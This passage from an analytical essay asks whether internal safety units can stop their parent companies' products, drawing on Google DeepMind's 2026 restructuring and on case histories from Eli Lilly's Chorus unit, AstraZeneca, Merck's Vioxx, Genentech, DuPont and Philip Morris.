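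Some employees saw the change as a further loss of influence for a once-independent unit, noting that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice-president, not a chief executive, as Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported. One engineer told Nolan it was a "small step" in a longer trend. Google denied that power was moving from London to its California headquarters.

The title may matter less than it seems. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had already been more closely involved than Hassabis in recent model releases, and Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues for a while. If so, Hassabis's personal influence over releases had probably been shrinking before August, which weakens his argument that a trusted insider protects safety better than a board.

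A less prominent change followed at the end of the month, when Google decided to move a team of about 90 people working on AI's risks and social effects out of the lab and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the wider reorganisation to early September.

The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relies on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, staff feared losing their independence. They also feared losing contact with Gemini's developers, without which they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in the lab, but Google refused.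 The company said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

Google could have made the better argument that a team outside the lab is more independent, because it no longer works for the executive who has to ship Gemini. Drug-safety rules similarly require the people who check a study to be separate from the people who run it. But separation helps only if the reviewers keep full access and report to someone with no stake in the findings, and a division that lobbies governments has its own reasons to prefer reassuring ones. In 2024 Pichai had moved other responsibility staff the opposite way, to be closer to where Google built its models, so the company has now defended both arrangements as good for safety.

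The earlier example of a lab close to the products suggests that integration could make reviewers less likely to learn the facts about a danger. Suppose their chance falls from 90 to 60 per cent, while the managers' chance stays at 50 per cent.

| | Reviewers close to developers | Reviewers moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Managers learn the facts and decide for themselves | 50% | 50% |
| Only the reviewers learn the facts, so their advice decides | 45% | 30% |
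| Nobody learns the facts | 5% | 20% |

The reviewers lose influence and, with these invented numbers, four times as many dangers go unnoticed. The loss would be smaller if Google guaranteed the team early access to every model, or if other testers in the lab, where Google still has technical safety teams, took over the work.

Staff in London also began trying to form a union in May 2026, partly over the military work. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. Nolan reported that by August the two sides still disagreed about which employees a union would represent. A recognised union could bargain over working conditions and perhaps protect people who refuse certain projects, but it would not ordinarily get a vote on releases.

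The reorganised lab has become quicker. Google released its Gemini 4 models in the autumn, and the one released on 18 November was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. A lab can release models faster and still review them carefully if the models are similar and the tests are largely automatic, but anyone who wants to investigate a vague worry has less time to do so.

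### Records that would show whether integration helped

Judging whether integration strengthens or weakens a lab's power to delay requires knowing when reviewers raised each concern and what happened next. Counting delays would not be enough, because a lab would have none if its reviewers fixed every danger during design or if its managers ignored the dangers.

Google could publish a log of its launch reviews, with technical details removed. For each concern, the log would need to show when someone raised it, the launch date planned at the time, the change reviewers requested, the change developers made, and the office of whoever accepted any remaining risk. Suppose reviewers raised 40 concerns over a year. If developers fixed 35 of them before anyone had set a launch date, working closely with developers would be helping reviewers as Hassabis hopes. If 35 were still open in launch week,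 and an executive accepted the risk each time, the reviewers would have little more power than the people who objected to Bard.

The same information from before April 2023 would allow a fair comparison, although competition has increased so much since then that it would explain some of any difference. Comparing the months before and after September 2026 would reduce this problem. It should be easy to measure the responsibility team's access to unreleased models, the computing power available to it, and the number of days between its receiving a model and the launch.

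For military work, the most useful documents would be the ethics review of the drone contest and any review of the classified agreement. If the same reviewers approved both outcomes for consistent reasons, Google's process would look much better than its critics believe. If they objected to the agreement and managers signed it anyway, or if nobody asked them, the drone decision would be weak evidence of the lab's power over anything Google badly wants. Much of the agreement is classified, but the dates of the reviews and the names of the offices that approved it probably don't need to be.

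## Do drug research units stop their own products?

Drug companies leave a much better public record of refusals than Google's launch reviews, which have left almost none. They stop most of the drugs they test in people, and outsiders can follow a drug from trial to trial and see who dropped it and when.

Drug research units have a fairly encouraging record of stopping drugs that do not work. They stop them sooner when they have other drugs to develop, or when their staff gain nothing by continuing. But a company loses little by dropping a drug it could probably never have sold. The painkiller Vioxx is a harder test because it worked and earned Merck $2.5 billion a year, but also caused heart attacks. Merck withdrew it four and a half years after a large trial first showed signs of this risk.

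### Why a weak drug keeps going

In a Phase I trial, a company gives a new drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. In Phase II, the company tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase III, the company tests it on hundreds or thousands more, and regulators rely mostly on those results when they decide whether the company may sell the drug.

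After each phase the company can stop or pay for the next one. The managers who make that choice may have reasons of their own to continue, as Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, show with a simple model. Let p be the chance that a Phase II trial succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A whatever the company could get for the drug by giving up now. The company should go ahead only if

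pX − I ≥ A

A manager whose job or reputation depends on the drug also gains something personally from continuing. If that gain counts for b in the manager's mind, the manager goes ahead when

pX − I + b ≥ A

Suppose success is worth $300 million, the trial costs $25 million and the company could sell the abandoned compound for $5 million. The trial is worth running if the chance of success is at least 10 per cent. A manager who places a value of $15 million on keeping the project going will run the trial even if the chance is only 5 per cent. The manager doesn't have to be cynical, since the $15 million can also represent honest over-optimism.

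Large companies employ people like this too, but someone more senior usually chooses among many drugs and has no special attachment to any of them. A small company with one drug has no such person, and its managers may have to close the company if they stop the trial.

Guedj and Scharfstein tested the idea on 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. They classed companies with annual revenue of $30 million or less as small, or "early stage", and split these by whether they held at least $30 million in cash.

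| Company | Drugs in Phase I | Reached Phase II within two years | Of those, reached Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Small, little cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Small, plenty of cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

The small companies advanced more of their drugs, but more of those drugs then failed. Tumours shrank in about 6 per cent of patients in the small companies' Phase II trials, compared with 12 per cent in the large companies' trials. Among drugs that had moved quickly to Phase II, regulators eventually approved 29 per cent of those from large companies and 8.5 per cent of those from small ones.

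The evidence is against the idea that small companies were simply taking more risk, accepting more failures in exchange for bigger successes. Their drugs were no more novel on average, and the few they launched sold worse, at about $13 million in the first year compared with $100 million for the large companies' drugs. It is harder to rule out that large companies were just better at running trials. Some of the samples are also small, and the last row of the table depends on a single drug.

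Among the small companies, those with plenty of cash were much less willing to stop developing a drug than those with little, apparently because nobody outside had to agree to pay for the next trial. This makes it harder to argue that guaranteed funding, of the kind DeepMind's founders wanted, makes a lab more cautious. Secure funding helps people refuse somebody else's product, but it also lets them persist with their own. Google DeepMind now both builds Gemini and judges whether it is safe.

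Contracts can have a similar effect, since a commitment that protects a project from a parent company's changes of mind also protects bad projects. Guedj's *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance* followed 4,057 drug candidates at 40 large companies. The companies were developing 447 of these under contract with the smaller firms that had discovered them. They continued the contract projects more often than their own, but the contract projects succeeded less often. Guedj attributes this to the rigidity of contracts, which makes it harder for a company to change course when the results disappoint.

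### A unit with no stake in the drug

In 2001 Eli Lilly, an American drug company, designed a small autonomous unit called Chorus to remove the personal gain from continuing to develop a drug. Chorus takes drugs only as far as "proof of concept", meaning evidence from small trials that a drug probably works and has no obvious serious side effects. It then recommends that Lilly continue or stop.

Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) gives the fullest description of Chorus's incentives. Neil Bodick, who designed Chorus, co-wrote the article, so it is more reliable on the unit's intentions than on its results. The staff judge an experiment by how much it raises or lowers the estimated chance that a drug will reach the market. Each person works on several drugs at once. Nobody follows a drug into later development, so nobody's next job depends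 on its survival.

Chorus received about a tenth of what Lilly spent on early-stage development. It had 24 employees and spent about 80 per cent of its budget on outside experts and contractors, who did most of the work. This presumably made trials easier to stop too, since stopping one ended a contract without putting a colleague out of work.

One of Chorus's early cases was a treatment for psychosis that the article calls X32. Lilly had started work on it in 2001. Three years later, brain scans showed that very little of the drug reached the brain, but the development team argued that tiny amounts might be enough and continued. In 2006 Lilly's managers gave X32 to Chorus, which ran new small trials and showed within seven months that it had no benefit. Chorus also revived a drug that Lilly had abandoned because similar compounds affected patients' sight. Small trials showed no such problem,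 and Lilly resumed development.

By the end of 2007, Lilly's Chorus unit had finished with seven drugs and recommended stopping three. Pharmafile later reported that Chorus had tested 17 drugs, six of them with positive results. Lilly estimated that the unit got its results about a year sooner than usual and at half the cost. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) reports that the unit saved substantial time and money over its first ten years. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) reports that Chorus was three to ten times as productive as Lilly's traditional research.

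Those comparisons somewhat overstate Chorus's advantage. Longman points out in *Lilly's Chorus Experiment* that Lilly's ordinary teams spent more because they did more, such as working out how to manufacture a drug while the early trials were still running. When a Chorus drug succeeded, Lilly needed another six to twelve months to do the work Chorus had skipped. The drugs were also not randomly assigned to the two systems, and Chorus got many that Lilly had already shelved.

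Lilly's managers decided whether to stop a drug, and Chorus never had that power. Lilly's main research organisation was sceptical of the unit and perhaps anxious about jobs. Chorus had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense because it produced clear answers to questions that others in the company had been unable or unwilling to settle. Three of its first four drugs failed, two of them so clearly that the rest of Lilly became more willing to send it work. Its founders also discussed spinning Chorus out with venture capital firms, but Lilly's chief executive and other senior managers refused, hoping to use it to change the main organisation. Start Up's *Flexion* reported that the founders later left to start their own company.

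Chorus was also much better placed to discover that a drug did not work than that it was harmful. To save time, it left out two-year cancer studies and started longer toxicity tests without finishing them. This made sense because its drugs would face years of further testing, but a drug with a slow or rare side effect could pass every test Chorus ran.

### AstraZeneca changes what it rewards

AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish company, was not good at dropping weak drugs, though on Guedj and Scharfstein's theory it should have been, because it had plenty of others to choose from. When its scientists reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010, they found that unusually many of its drugs had passed Phase I and unusually many had then failed in Phase II.

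The reason seems to have been how AstraZeneca judged its teams. Krol (2014) reports in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* that managers evaluated teams by how many compounds they had in active testing, so the teams advanced almost anything that met a minimal standard. Many projects carried "back-up" molecules that were often nearly identical to the main one. One project had seven, and all seven failed because of the same toxic effect. In 40 per cent of the projects that failed because the drug did not work, the team said it had lacked either good evidence linking the drug's biological target to the disease or a reliable animal model.

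From 2011 AstraZeneca asked its teams to justify a drug on five points, called the five Rs: the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Teams had to explain why they expected the drug to affect the disease, and the company deliberately ran fewer projects. By AstraZeneca's own figures, the share of selected drug candidates that completed Phase III rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016.

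This is a large improvement, but the new rules don't explain all of it. *Six decades of evidence* points out that AstraZeneca changed its science at the same time, including how it chose targets and patients. Failure rates were also falling across the industry, according to *The endless frontier?*. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the results came from well-established targets, where success is easier. Since a drug usually takes more than five years to get from selection to the end of Phase III, the 19 per cent must also combine the results of different drugs at different stages.

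Krol reported in 2014 that AstraZeneca's success rate had fallen in Phase I but risen in Phase II. This is more convincing evidence that teams had started dropping doubtful drugs earlier, because better drugs alone would have raised both rates.

AI companies could copy this way of rewarding teams more easily than they could copy a drug regulator's licensing system. If managers judge a lab by how many models it ships, its reviewers are in roughly the same position as AstraZeneca's teams before 2011. Managers could instead count the dangers a team finds and resolves before a launch date is set. That would be closer to what Chorus rewarded, although teams might then report trivial dangers.

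### Drugs that fail and drugs that harm

Drug companies also stop many products for safety reasons. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed 56 per cent of Phase II and Phase III failures to drugs not working and 28 per cent to safety. At AstraZeneca, safety was the main reason for stopping projects before Phase II, and it accounted for more than half of all the projects the company ended.

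These decisions protect patients, but they rarely put a research unit under much pressure. A drug in Phase I has no customers, and stopping it saves the cost of the later trials. If the drug is plainly toxic, a regulator would probably refuse it anyway. The parent's gain from overruling its researchers (G in the earlier condition) is therefore small or even negative.

Once a drug is on sale, the company has already paid for the trials and the factory, and every further month brings in money. Evidence of harm is also usually less clear, because a common and obvious side effect would have shown up earlier. A research unit that has stopped dozens of toxic drugs before launch has therefore shown that it can recognise danger, but not that it can stop a successful product.

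A company may even welcome a reason to stop a drug that works. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects to see what happened when one company bought another. If the buyer already had a competing drug, it was about 23 per cent less likely to continue the project than a buyer without one. The effect was strongest when the buyer had few other competitors and many years left on its patent. The economists estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of the acquisitions they studied were "killer acquisitions", which the buyer made to end the project.

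Their best-known example is Questcor, which sold Acthar, a hormone treatment for a rare form of epilepsy in infants, at a price that rose above $34,000 a vial. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a potential rival. The US Federal Trade Commission accused it of doing so to keep the rival off the market, and Questcor's new owner paid $100 million in 2017 to settle the case.

AT&T treated Clarence Hickman's tape recorder similarly. In both cases the company readily stopped a product because doing so protected sales. The number of products a company cancels is therefore weak evidence of its caution unless one also knows how much money each decision cost.

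### What Genentech's independence covered

People often cite Genentech as an example of a research company that kept its character under a much larger owner. In 1990 the Swiss drug maker Roche paid $2.1 billion for about 60 per cent of it. In June 1999 Roche bought the remaining shares under an option it already held, and a month later it began selling some of them back to the public. An affiliation agreement then set out how the two companies would deal with each other.

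For much of the next decade, Genentech's board had three directors from Roche, three independents and Genentech's chief executive, which looks like a smaller version of the 3-3-3 board DeepMind wanted. But the agreement let Roche demand seats in proportion to its shares at any time, so it could have taken a majority. The agreement gave firmer protection on price. To absorb Genentech, Roche had to either get the consent of most of the other shareholders or pay a price based on valuations by two investment banks.

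In July 2008 Roche offered $89 a share for the 44 per cent of Genentech it did not own. A committee of Genentech's independent directors rejected the offer. Roche then offered shareholders $86.50 directly, but in March 2009 it agreed to pay $95, or about $46.8 billion in all. The independent directors had secured roughly $3 billion more for shareholders than the first offer.

The carve-out worked because outsiders held the rights and had a strong financial reason to use them. It protected their money but gave nobody a say over whether a medicine was safe, and it ended when Roche bought them out.

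Roche chose to keep Genentech's research separate afterwards. Genentech Research and Early Development (gRED) stayed in South San Francisco with its own head and projects. Roche also had another research organisation, based mainly in Basel. In 2025 gRED was still a separate unit, led by the computational biologist Aviv Regev. Roche had an obvious reason to keep it separate, since the scientists were much of what it had paid for and they could leave. But the separation is a management decision that Roche can reverse.

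gRED also controls only the early part of a drug's life. It can choose what to study and can drop a drug after disappointing early trials. Organisations that serve the whole Roche group are responsible for large trials and marketed medicines. Genentech's scientists therefore have the most freedom to stop a drug early in its development, when stopping it costs least.

No public case shows Genentech wanting to stop a medicine for safety reasons while Roche wanted to continue. The case closest in time to Roche's buyout of Genentech is Raptiva, a psoriasis drug that Genentech sold in the United States. After a few patients developed a rare and usually fatal brain infection, Genentech announced on 8 April 2009 that it would withdraw the drug, two weeks after the buyout was completed. European regulators had already recommended suspending sales, and Raptiva brought in only about 1 per cent of Genentech's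 revenue, so the two companies had little reason to disagree.

Genentech resisted when more was at stake, in the case of Avastin, one of its best-selling cancer drugs. In 2010 the FDA, the US drug regulator, proposed to withdraw its approval of Avastin for breast cancer because later trials had found serious side effects and no clear evidence that patients lived longer. Genentech contested the proposal at a public hearing and lost in 2011. It had scientific arguments and the support of some patients and doctors. But the research company and its parent both opposed the withdrawal, and an outside regulator had to make the decision.

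### What Merck knew about Vioxx

Merck Research Laboratories was large, well funded and highly respected, and its president was one of the most powerful people at Merck. If influence inside the parent company were enough to stop a dangerous product, the lab should have been well placed to stop one.

Vioxx was a new kind of painkiller. Older ones such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach and cause bleeding. Vioxx blocked only COX-2, so it was expected to give the same relief with fewer ulcers.

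The possible danger came from the same selectivity. COX-2 helps the body make a substance that keeps blood from clotting, while COX-1 helps make one that promotes clots. Older painkillers reduce both substances, but Vioxx reduced only the one that prevents clotting, which might make clots and heart attacks more likely. Merck's scientists discussed this possibility before the drug was on sale. In memos and emails from 1996 and 1997, which The Wall Street Journal reported in 2004, some of them expected more heart problems among patients on Vioxx than among patients on an older drug. Merck later said they were commenting on the older drugs, which can thin the blood as aspirin does.

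The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. By then Merck had begun VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, to show that the drug was easier on the stomach than naproxen. People on Vioxx had serious stomach and bowel problems less than half as often as those on naproxen, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with four in the naproxen group.

When Edward Scolnick, the president of Merck Research Laboratories, saw the results in March 2000, he suspected almost at once that the drug was responsible for the heart problems. He wrote to colleagues that the problems were "clearly there" and "mechanism based as we worried it was".

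Merck then argued instead that naproxen had protected patients' hearts and Vioxx had not affected them. The trial had no placebo group, so this was possible. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks (16 of 20), and even aspirin usually prevents no more than about a third. With so few heart attacks, though, chance could have exaggerated the difference between the drugs, and a smaller protective effect could have explained part of it. Merck also pointed to its other trials, in which patients on Vioxx had no more heart attacks than patients on a placebo.

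Merck planned a trial to measure Vioxx's risk to the heart, which could have settled the question, but dropped it in 2002. Meanwhile, it kept promoting the drug, and in September 2001 the FDA warned that its promotion played down the heart findings. When the agency proposed a prominent heart warning on the label that autumn, Scolnick told colleagues that Merck would not accept it. The label that Merck and the FDA agreed on in April 2002 described the VIGOR results in a less prominent section.

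A trial called APPROVe, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, showed by accident that the drug raised the risk of clotting problems. About 2,600 people took either Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 on the placebo. That is 1.5 cases a year for every 100 people on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. In a Phase II trial with 100 patients in each group for a year, the same rates would have meant one or two cases on Vioxx and about one on the placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

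APPROVe's outside safety monitors recommended stopping the trial in September 2004, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide within about a week, on 30 September. Merck said it could probably have kept selling the drug with a stronger warning. This was plausible, since a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 the following February that Vioxx could return to the market. Once APPROVe, a placebo trial, had ruled out the naproxen explanation, Merck acted faster than the law required.

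### The critics and the Martin report

Lawsuits made millions of pages of Merck's documents public. Several researchers who wrote about these documents had also worked as consultants for the people suing, which gave them access to the documents and a reason to interpret them harshly.

Krumholz and colleagues (2007), in *What Have We Learnt from Vioxx?*, argue that Merck had reason to suspect Vioxx's risk to the heart before the FDA approved the drug, and chose not to run the trials that would have measured it. The New England Journal of Medicine article on the VIGOR trial left out three heart attacks. In 2005 the journal's editors complained that at least two of the authors, both Merck employees, had known about them months before publication. The authors replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. That date was a month earlier than the one for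 stomach problems, so the article counted stomach problems, which Vioxx reduced, for longer than heart attacks.

The most serious finding comes from Psaty and Kronmal (2008), who examined deaths in two trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In April 2001, Merck's own analysts counted 34 deaths among about 1,070 people on Vioxx and 12 among a similar number on a placebo. In July, Merck gave the FDA a different analysis, which left out people who had died some time after they stopped taking the drug and showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. Both ways of counting are legitimate, and the deaths had many causes, but a regulator would have wanted to see the first analysis as well. One of the trials was still running and had no data monitoring committee.

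Merck's defence is in a report by John Martin, a former federal judge. A committee of the company's directors hired him in 2004, and his investigation cost Merck $21 million. He concluded in 2006 that Merck's executives and scientists had acted with integrity. In his view, they sincerely believed the naproxen explanation, had reasonable evidence for it, and gave the VIGOR results to the FDA promptly. He also thought that if they had believed Vioxx caused heart attacks, it would have made no sense for them to keep testing it against a placebo for years, with outside monitors watching, in trials that were likely to expose them.

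That last argument makes it hard to believe that Merck deliberately planned to hide a known danger. But Martin was answering a question about honesty, and his client was the company under investigation. Merck's scientists could have been sincere and still demanded less evidence for the convenient explanation than for the inconvenient one. In March 2000, Scolnick believed the drug was to blame. He then accepted a theory that allowed his company to keep selling it, and the trial that could have proved him wrong never took place.

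The research arm also had plenty of power. Scolnick could argue with the FDA on Merck's behalf and had a large say in which trials the company ran. He used his position to defend a drug his own laboratories had discovered. A unit like Chorus, with no stake in Vioxx and the money to run one decisive trial, might have found out by 2002 or 2003 whether the drug was safe. Drug companies had learned to use such units on doubtful drugs before launch, when a clear answer would save them money.

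Merck sold roughly $10 billion of Vioxx between the VIGOR results and the withdrawal. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault, and in 2011 it paid another $950 million to settle criminal and civil charges over how it had marketed the drug. Pills are cheap to make, so even after those payments and its legal fees, Merck may have profited from the delay in withdrawing the drug.

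## What happens when a lab's findings threaten the parent's sales? DuPont and Philip Morris

Merck's research chief defended Vioxx after a trial suggested it caused heart attacks. At DuPont and Philip Morris, scientists found hazards in products their parent companies were selling and reported the hazards to managers. Both companies went on selling the products for years and restricted who could learn about the findings. Three scientists who tried to publish lost their labs or their jobs. DuPont's lab persuaded the company to abandon at least one product, but apparently before the product had any customers.

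### Haskell Laboratory and the dye workers

In 1929 doctors were finding bladder cancer in a growing number of workers at a DuPont dye plant in New Jersey. The company's medical director, George Gehrmann, travelled to Germany, where dye workers had the same disease. He then recommended that DuPont set up a lab to test its products and processes for harm. DuPont paid for the Haskell Laboratory, which opened in 1935 with a staff of nine, according to *Curbing the Toxic Work Environment* (2020), an archivist's history from Hagley.

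At first Haskell's money came from the DuPont departments that asked it for tests, so a manager might be paying for evidence against his own product. At the lab's dedication, Lammot du Pont, the company's president, predicted that the sales department would ask why the lab produced data that might make customers think DuPont's products were unsafe. *Haskell's Mission*, a DuPont brochure from about 1980, reprints his remarks. By then Haskell belonged to a central research department that reported to DuPont's Executive Committee. Haskell's scientists could recommend against using a chemical, but the brochure mentions no right to stop its use.

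Wilhelm Hueper, a German-trained pathologist in Philadelphia, had warned DuPont's leadership in 1932 that its dye workers would develop bladder cancer, as European dye workers had. He was told that the company had no cases. About four months later, Gehrmann visited him and said there were now 26. Hueper told him to expect more, because he thought the disease took about fifteen years to appear and DuPont had started hiring dye workers in 1917. This is Hueper's own recollection, from an interview quoted in *Workers Died of Dyes* (Nabavizadeh, Amend and Breyer, 2021).

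Hueper joined Haskell in 1934, as DuPont was setting it up. Other researchers had failed to produce bladder tumours in rabbits and mice with the suspected dye chemicals. Hueper chose dogs because he thought their bodies processed them much as human bodies do. He gave 16 dogs one of the chemicals, beta-naphthylamine, for two to three years and kept four others for comparison. Thirteen of the 16 developed bladder tumours.

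He also asked to see the dye plant, where he found dyestuffs scattered about. He reported this to executives, who restricted his access. Nabavizadeh and colleagues write that DuPont obstructed his attempts to publish the dog experiments and dismissed him in late 1937. The full results came out in 1938, but DuPont kept making and using beta-naphthylamine until 1955.

In 1976 DuPont said that 339 of about 2,000 workers exposed to the chemical between 1919 and 1955 had developed bladder cancer. That is 17 per cent, and the count leaves out people who fell ill after leaving the company. Since the cancer takes so long to appear, many of these workers would have become ill even if DuPont had stopped in 1938. The totals don't show how many cases came from the extra seventeen years of exposure.

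DuPont gives a different account of its response in the brochure. It says it improved its processes, examined and treated workers, and built closed production systems that cut exposure below what instruments of the time could measure. These steps may well have prevented some cancers. But exposure below that level was not necessarily safe, and DuPont restricted the plant access of the scientist best placed to check whether it was.

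### PFOA in the tap water

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. It bought the chemical from 3M. PFOA belongs to a family of chemicals called PFAS, which persist in the environment and build up in people's bodies.

Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, compared once-secret industry documents with the published science. In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist found that Teflon chemicals enlarged rats' livers at low doses, and advised workers to handle them with extreme care. By 1970 DuPont's Haskell Laboratory had found PFOA highly toxic when inhaled, and in 1979 it reported that dogs had died two days after a single dose. The public did not have firm evidence that PFAS were toxic until the late 1990s.

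In 1981, 3M told DuPont that PFOA seemed to cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont moved women out of the Teflon unit and learned that two babies recently born to workers there had defects of the eye or face. So few births could not prove that PFOA was the cause, but DuPont did not publish what it knew.

Three years later DuPont tested tap water from communities near the plant and found PFOA in it. Managers met in May 1984 to discuss cutting emissions. One manager wrote in notes that the legal and medical departments would likely want to eliminate PFOA entirely and had no incentive to take any other position. The managers thought the available changes would endanger the business, and DuPont kept using PFOA.

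The remark resembles Sergey Brin's objection that outside overseers have distorted incentives. That is a fair point, but a manager who discounts every warning for this reason cannot learn from the medical department that a product is dangerous.

In 1991 DuPont's scientists set an internal limit of one part per billion for PFOA in drinking water. Water in one nearby district contained about three times as much, and DuPont did not make this public. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a recent review, finds that the early discovery of contaminated water apparently did not lead to an intense effort to understand or control the spread of these chemicals.

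The documents came out because a farmer, Wilbur Tennant, sued DuPont in 1999 over the deaths of his cattle. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained the company's papers and sent many of them to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2001. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's charges that it had failed to report what it knew. DuPont did not admit liability. It said that it had interpreted the reporting rules differently and that nobody had shown PFOA to harm people.

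In 1984 that last point was reasonable, since most of the evidence came from animals. But outside scientists could hardly look for harm among people drinking the water until those scientists knew it contained PFOA. Residents later sued, and as a result DuPont had to fund a panel of independent epidemiologists. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

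### A flame retardant that DuPont dropped

Haskell sometimes recommended that DuPont not use a material at all. DuPont gives one example in its brochure, a brominated biphenyl that the company had found effective at protecting synthetic fibres from fire. Haskell tested the chemical's long-term effects on animals that swallowed it, and DuPont dropped the chemical because of the results.

The decision looks good in hindsight. Other companies began selling chemicals of this type in 1970, and American factories made about 13.3 million pounds of them by 1976, according to ATSDR, the US agency that studies toxic substances. In 1973 someone in Michigan mistook one of these chemicals for a nutrient and mixed it into animal feed, and thousands of farm animals had to be killed.

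DuPont wrote the brochure to make a good impression and didn't include a date or the study's results. But the story is plausible, and other companies' sales suggest that DuPont gave up a product with a real market.

The same lab warned DuPont about the flame retardant and PFOA, so the lab's expertise can't explain why DuPont heeded only the warning about the flame retardant. DuPont apparently had no flame retardant customers to disappoint and no earlier victims who might sue, but by 1984 it had been making Teflon with PFOA for more than thirty years. Drug companies are similarly much more willing to drop toxic drugs before they go on sale than after.

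### Rats, nicotine and a withdrawn paper

Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in 1980 to help develop a safer cigarette. Its managers believed that people smoked mainly for nicotine's effects on the brain, but nicotine also strains the heart. DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele tested several hundred modified versions of nicotine, looking for one that would have the same effects on the brain without straining the heart, and found one promising compound. The fullest account is *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, his sworn evidence in the US government's racketeering case against cigarette companies.

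To judge the substitutes, the researchers first needed a good test of how rewarding nicotine itself was. They put a rat in a chamber with two levers, one that did nothing and one that sent nicotine into the rat's vein. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage rats to press the lever, which made it hard to tell whether the rats were pressing for nicotine. DeNoble and Mele managed without food by delivering each dose over 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13.

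The rats kept pressing, and pressed more often when each dose was smaller. They stopped taking nicotine when given a drug that blocked its effects in the brain, but not when given one that blocked its effects only in the rest of the body. They were therefore pressing for nicotine's effects on the brain.

This did not prove that nicotine was addictive. DeNoble used about 18 rats, which worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine. In other experiments, the rats' behaviour did not change when researchers withdrew nicotine. DeNoble had told managers that the lever test alone could not establish addiction, but government researchers used that test to judge whether people were likely to abuse a drug.

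Philip Morris restricted the work from the start. For about two years the researchers could not discuss it with colleagues, and the rats arrived at night or very early in the morning. Only directors, more senior staff and some executives in New York could get the reports. DeNoble's manager, Jim Charles, confirmed the restriction in a 1983 memo recommending DeNoble for promotion. In the same memo, Charles singled out the finding that rats showed no withdrawal effects as the most important for the industry. DeNoble testified that the withdrawal study was the only one managers encouraged him to publish.

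At a presentation in New York in 1982, an executive asked DeNoble why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". The company approved DeNoble's paper on the lever experiments in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it. In July, Charles and the research director, Thomas Osdene, told him to withdraw it. Lawyers had come earlier that year to copy the lab's records because the industry expected lawsuits.

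Philip Morris still wanted the research. It promoted DeNoble in August 1983 and in January 1984 told him to expand the lab. Executives were especially interested in acetaldehyde, another substance in smoke, because he had found that rats pressed a lever for acetaldehyde and nicotine together more than the separate effects of the two would predict. They asked which ratio of the two was most rewarding. DeNoble did not know whether the company ever used that ratio in a cigarette.

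On 5 April 1984 Charles praised the lab's work and then told DeNoble to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. The researchers were told that their findings were inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. The company cancelled their passes. When it called DeNoble back a week later to open a safe, the cages, equipment and data were gone. He chose to stay on the payroll while he looked for work, rather than take a much lesser job or leave with a cash settlement.

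In 1986 DeNoble and Mele presented some of their results at conferences. Philip Morris's lawyers wrote to remind them of their confidentiality agreements, which had no end date, and to threaten action. The researchers then withdrew the lever paper again. They testified before Congress on 28 April 1994, after Philip Morris agreed to release them from the agreements.

Philip Morris denied that it had suppressed the research or that the research had found nicotine addictive. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994), the company said that almost every industry reviews its employees' papers before publication. It added that DeNoble had published five papers from his nicotine research at the company, and that it had once told him not to publish because he had skipped the review. That explanation could fit 1986, but not 1983, when DeNoble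 says the company had already approved his paper. Philip Morris would not comment on the 1983 paper, according to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*.

DeNoble was a government witness recalling events from about twenty years earlier, but the promotion memo and the lawyers' letters support important parts of his account. In 2006 the court ruled that Philip Morris and other companies had deceived the public for decades about smoking and nicotine.

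No lab could realistically have stopped Philip Morris from selling cigarettes, its main business. A lab could have helped the company warn smokers or make a less harmful cigarette. DeNoble concluded that Philip Morris was not committed to making a safer cigarette, because it had stopped supporting research that was making progress towards one.

### The laboratory in Cologne

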